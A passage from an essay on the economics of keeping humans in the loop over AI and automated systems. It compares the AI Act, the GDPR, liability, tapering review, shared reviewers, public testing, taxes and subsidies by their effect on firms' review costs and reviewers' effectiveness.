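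Article 14 is strongest on a reviewer's power and knowledge, which a manufacturer can build into a product. Concentration and motivation depend much more on workload, pay and what managers reward. A reviewer with 12 seconds for each decision may never override the machine, despite having full authority to do so.

From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) found that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. This doesn't show that the software was right in the other cases, because clerks had little time to check. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal later ruled against the scheme, and the government abandoned it.

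In a wider review that Sterz and colleagues discuss, Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight and found little evidence that people can do what the policies expect of them. People sometimes accept wrong outputs and sometimes override right ones, and neither training them nor showing them the system's confidence has helped consistently. Green proposes requiring evidence that people can supervise a particular system before anyone relies on them to do so. A firm could supply some of that evidence by planting errors and measuring how many its supervisors catch, and a regulator could set a minimum rate. Testing supervisors this way seems more useful than certifying that they have been trained.

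Sterz and colleagues cite some encouraging evidence, including cases in which operators caught the machine's errors. They also cite a promising design in which the AI proposes a set of possible answers instead of a single one. The system acts by itself if the set contains only one answer, and a person chooses if it contains several. On some tasks this made the joint decisions more accurate, and it spares people from approving cases where they have nothing to add.

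Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has given people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A firm may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand that a human intervene and can contest the result.

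The word "solely" creates an incentive for nominal review. If a lender adds an employee who approves every rejection, it can argue that the decision is no longer solely automated and that Article 22 doesn't apply. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this by requiring the employee to have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Article 22 therefore still applies to the agency when a clerk at the lender merely follows the score.

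The right to demand human intervention costs a firm less than reviewing every decision, because only some people use it. But like the complaints rule in Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act, it protects only people who know that something went wrong.

### Liability and insurance

Liability changes the loss L that a firm suffers from an uncaught error. If the invoice firm had to pay for all the harm, it would keep checking until the error rate fell to about 0.41 percent, even if no law required reviewers. Below that rate, it could close its review desk, unlike a firm under a permanent mandate. It could also spend the money on a better AI or an automated check if either prevented more damage than a human reviewer. This freedom is the main advantage of liability, but it also means that liability can't guarantee human oversight.

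Under a new EU directive on product liability, the maker of software, including AI, can owe compensation for harm caused by a defect even if the maker wasn't careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It covers injuries, damage to private property and loss of private data, so a supplier company underpaid by the invoice system could claim nothing under it. The liability also falls mainly on the AI's maker, while the firm using the AI usually decides how many reviewers to employ.

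Victims must also find out about the error and prove where it came from. If they succeeded in only a quarter of cases, the invoice firm would expect to pay $50 of the $200 that each error costs other people. It would then close its desk at an error rate of about 0.65 percent, which is much closer to the rate with no liability to others than the rate with full liability is. Better records would help, and a law can require the firm to keep them, which adds a fairly low fixed cost.

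Firms can also accept liability voluntarily to show clients that their staff can still catch the AI's mistakes. Bauer analyses when contract law allows such a promise to pay to work. If a mistake costs the client €5,000 but the client can prove fault only half the time, the promised payment has to be at least €10,000 to cover the expected loss. Courts in common-law countries may refuse to enforce a payment far above the actual loss because they regard it as a penalty, and some firms are too small to pay it.

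Under Bauer's assumptions about five occupations in Britain and the United States, the promise could fully compensate clients in only two of the ten cases, British software development and British auditing. These results illustrate the legal obstacles but don't measure how courts behave. A firm that can't increase the payment can still make it easier for the client to prove fault, for instance by logging what the AI proposed and what the reviewer did.

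Even strict liability is unlikely to keep human observers in truck cabs. If it doubled a large fleet's crash costs, observers would still cost about three times as much as the crashes. A carrier would do better to buy more insurance or a safer automated system.

Insurance can weaken or strengthen the effect of liability. A carrier that pays the same premium whether or not it supervises its trucks gains little from careful supervision. An insurer that offers a discount for review gives the firm a reason to pay for it, and one that refuses to cover unsupervised machines effectively requires supervision. American carriers of ordinary freight need only $750,000 of liability cover, a minimum that dates from the 1980s. A bad crash can cost far more, and if the carrier has few assets, the victims bear the rest.

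### Utah's tapering review

A regulator can require a lot of supervision at first and less as evidence accumulates. Utah began such a pilot on 5 October 2026, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). An AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the physician reviews decisions after they are made, and after that checks a weekly sample.

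Reviewing only a sample of prescriptions reduces the variable cost of review but not the fixed cost. In a hypothetical example, a company has a physician review one prescription in ten. Each review takes five minutes at $150 an hour, or $12.50. Regardless of how many prescriptions are reviewed, the company also pays $60,000 a year to keep the physician under contract, maintain the records and have a procedure for problems.

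| Patients per week | Yearly cost of reviewing all | Yearly cost of reviewing a tenth | Saving | Cost per sampled prescription |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $73,000 | $61,300 | 16% | $589 |
| 200 | $190,000 | $73,000 | 62% | $70 |
| 2,000 | $1,360,000 | $190,000 | 86% | $18 |

A small company that cuts its reviews by 90% saves only a sixth of the cost. If the state then let it stop reviewing altogether, it would save another $61,300, more than five times what it saved by moving to samples. A taper therefore gives a small company a strong reason to lobby for permission to stop. A company with 2,000 patients a week has much less to gain from that permission.

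The fixed cost could be lower in Utah than in many other cases because the weekly sample doesn't need immediate review, so a physician who already works for a clinic can review it between other tasks. A state could reduce the cost further by letting several companies share a reviewing physician.

The thresholds of 100 and 500 patients provide limited evidence about safety. If the physician found no serious error among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent. After 500 without one, it could still be about 0.6 percent. That may be acceptable for acne creams, but the same schedule would be too short for a drug where one mistake in 200 could kill someone. A new version of the AI may also make mistakes that the old one never made, so the regulator should be able to restore full review after a major update or a bad sample.

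The pilot is evidence that a regulator is willing to try a taper, but after only two months it is weaker evidence that the taper works.

### Shared reviewers and public checking

Sharing a desk among ten firms lowered each firm's part of the fixed cost, which kept the invoice checks worthwhile until the error rate fell to about 0.43 percent. A policy that helps firms share a desk could therefore do nearly as much to keep the checks worthwhile as making firms liable for all the harm.

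A federal rule already requires institutions in American medical research to share human reviewers. Ethics boards check studies before they begin, and each hospital in a large study used to consult its own. Since January 2020, most federally funded studies at several American sites have had to rely on a single board, which removes repeated reviews of the same plan. But a mistake by that board affects every site, and its members may know little about local patients.

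The independent bodies that hear disputes under the EU's Digital Services Act do something similar for content moderation, since one body can serve many platforms. Platforms pay a fee per case, so their costs vary with the number of cases, and the body has to find enough cases to keep its reviewers busy. However, its rulings don't bind the platforms, and it reviews only posts that somebody disputes.

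A law could make competitors more willing to share a contractor by requiring the contractor to keep each company's failure rate confidential from the others, while giving a regulator access. The contractor would also need some protection against clients replacing it for finding too many errors, since that threat gives it a good reason to find fewer.

Public funding avoids this conflict. The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology has for years tested face-recognition algorithms from many companies and published their error rates. Buyers can use these results without running their own tests. A random sample like the invoice firm's costs $10,000, so a public body could test dozens of such systems for less than the cost of two review desks.

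Such testing supplements human review. It can show which system makes fewer errors, and it would prevent a manager from mistaking the accuracy of corrected work for the AI's own. But it doesn't catch errors in individual invoices, and a system may perform worse on a firm's own documents than on the public test. The body also has to keep testing as the systems change, which requires funding that continues after a change of government.

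### Taxes on people and machines

Taxes affect the relative price of people and machines. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of more than 25 percent. The rate on equipment and software was about 10 percent in the 2010s and fell to about 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform. A firm may therefore replace a worker with a machine that is no more productive, just because the machine is taxed less. The paper calculates that optimal taxes on labour and capital would raise employment by about 4 percent.

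American policy has since moved further in the other direction. In July 2025, Congress permanently allowed firms to deduct the full cost of most new equipment in the year they buy it. In 2017, by contrast, South Korea reduced a tax deduction for investment in automation, a change that newspapers called the first robot tax.

Lower taxes on labour would reduce both the fixed and the variable cost of human review. If both fell by 10 percent, the invoice firm would keep its review desk until the error rate fell to about 0.74 percent instead of 0.82 percent. The effect is modest for such a large tax cut because most of the money would go to workers who don't supervise anything. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo were concerned with employment, and a tax system that supports employment isn't necessarily a good way to pay for safety.

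A subsidy for review desks would be better targeted. At an error rate of 0.8 percent, $25,000 a year would persuade the invoice firm to keep its desk open and would spare other people more than $1 million of harm. At 0.6 percent, the subsidy would need to be $280,000, which is still less than the harm prevented. But the government can't easily see a firm's error rate. It would probably also pay firms that would have kept their reviewers anyway, and a firm could collect the money for reviewers who read nothing.

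No plausible subsidy would keep an observer in a truck. The carrier can afford at most 17.8 cents a mile for one, so taxpayers would have to pay the other 85 cents, or about $73,000 per truck each year at ordinary mileage. For the 200 trucks Aurora wanted on the road by the end of 2026, that would be $14.6 million a year. A subsidy works best where the firm is already close to keeping its supervisors.

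### The case against mandates

Critics argue that mandates protect jobs without improving safety. National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* claims that one-person train crews have been operating safely and that no substantial data show a need for a second person. The organisation supported the railways in court, so it is not neutral, but the agency's admission that it couldn't measure the benefits gives the criticism some support. Unions that defend two-person crews represent the people whose jobs depend on those crews, though they may still be right about the danger of one-person crews.

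A more serious objection is that a mandate can keep safer trucks off the road. At the price Aurora hopes to charge, a carrier that had to keep an observer in each truck wouldn't buy the automated system. Suppose human drivers on certain routes cause 100 serious injuries a year, automated trucks with nobody aboard would cause 40, and observers would reduce that to 30. A mandate intended to prevent ten injuries a year would then result in 60 more than having no mandate, because carriers would keep using human drivers.

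The same rule would be good if the automated trucks turned out to cause 150 injuries. For robotaxis, Waymo's record makes the critics' assumption fairly plausible. Automated trucks have driven too few miles with nobody aboard to know. Someone has to decide before the evidence is complete, and the harm from waiting depends on how quickly the evidence arrives.

Railways face a version of this problem because they compete with trucks. Their trade association's comments on the crew rule included a study warning that automation could give trucks a labour-cost advantage. If railways have to keep their crews and trucking companies don't, freight may move to trucks, regardless of the effect on total accidents. The agency had made a related argument in 2019, when it dropped its earlier proposal partly because a crew rule might hold back automation that could reduce accidents caused by people.

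Protecting people's livelihoods can be a good reason for a policy, but a crew rule is an expensive way to do it if the second person does little for safety. Paying or retraining displaced drivers would at least let the safer truck run. When the purpose is safety, the best mandates are probably those that let firms qualify for less supervision by showing that it is safe, because a firm that can never qualify has no reason to collect the evidence. Utah's schedule allows this, and the railway rule allows it in principle.

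The table compares the policies by what each does to a firm's costs and to the person doing the supervising.

| Policy | Cost it changes | Does it secure a human? | Is that human likely to be effective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required crew or observer | Makes an indivisible cost unavoidable | Yes, if the firm still uses the machine | Uncertain; long uneventful periods reduce attention |
| Limit on vehicles per supervisor | Raises staff cost per vehicle and limits pooling | Yes, if regulators enforce it | Yes for requests from the car; doubtful for constant watching |
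| AI Act Article 14 | Raises fixed cost and cost per check | Yes, for high-risk systems | Only if someone measures what reviewers catch |
| GDPR Article 22 | Adds a cost per contested decision | Partly; exceptions are broad | Better for contested cases than for routine approvals |
| Liability and insurance | Raises the firm's loss from each error | No | Yes, where errors come to light and the firm can pay |
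| Tapering review | Lowers variable cost over time | For as long as the schedule lasts | Yes at first; small samples find problems slowly |
| Shared reviewers | Divides fixed cost among firms | No, unless a law also requires review | Likely, if the reviewers are independent and busy |
| Public testing | Moves the cost of measuring errors to the state | No | Good at comparing systems; catches no individual errors |
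| Lower labour taxes | Lowers fixed and variable cost slightly | No | No direct effect |
| Subsidy for review desks | Lowers fixed cost | Only where the subsidy covers the firm's loss | Only if payment depends on errors caught |
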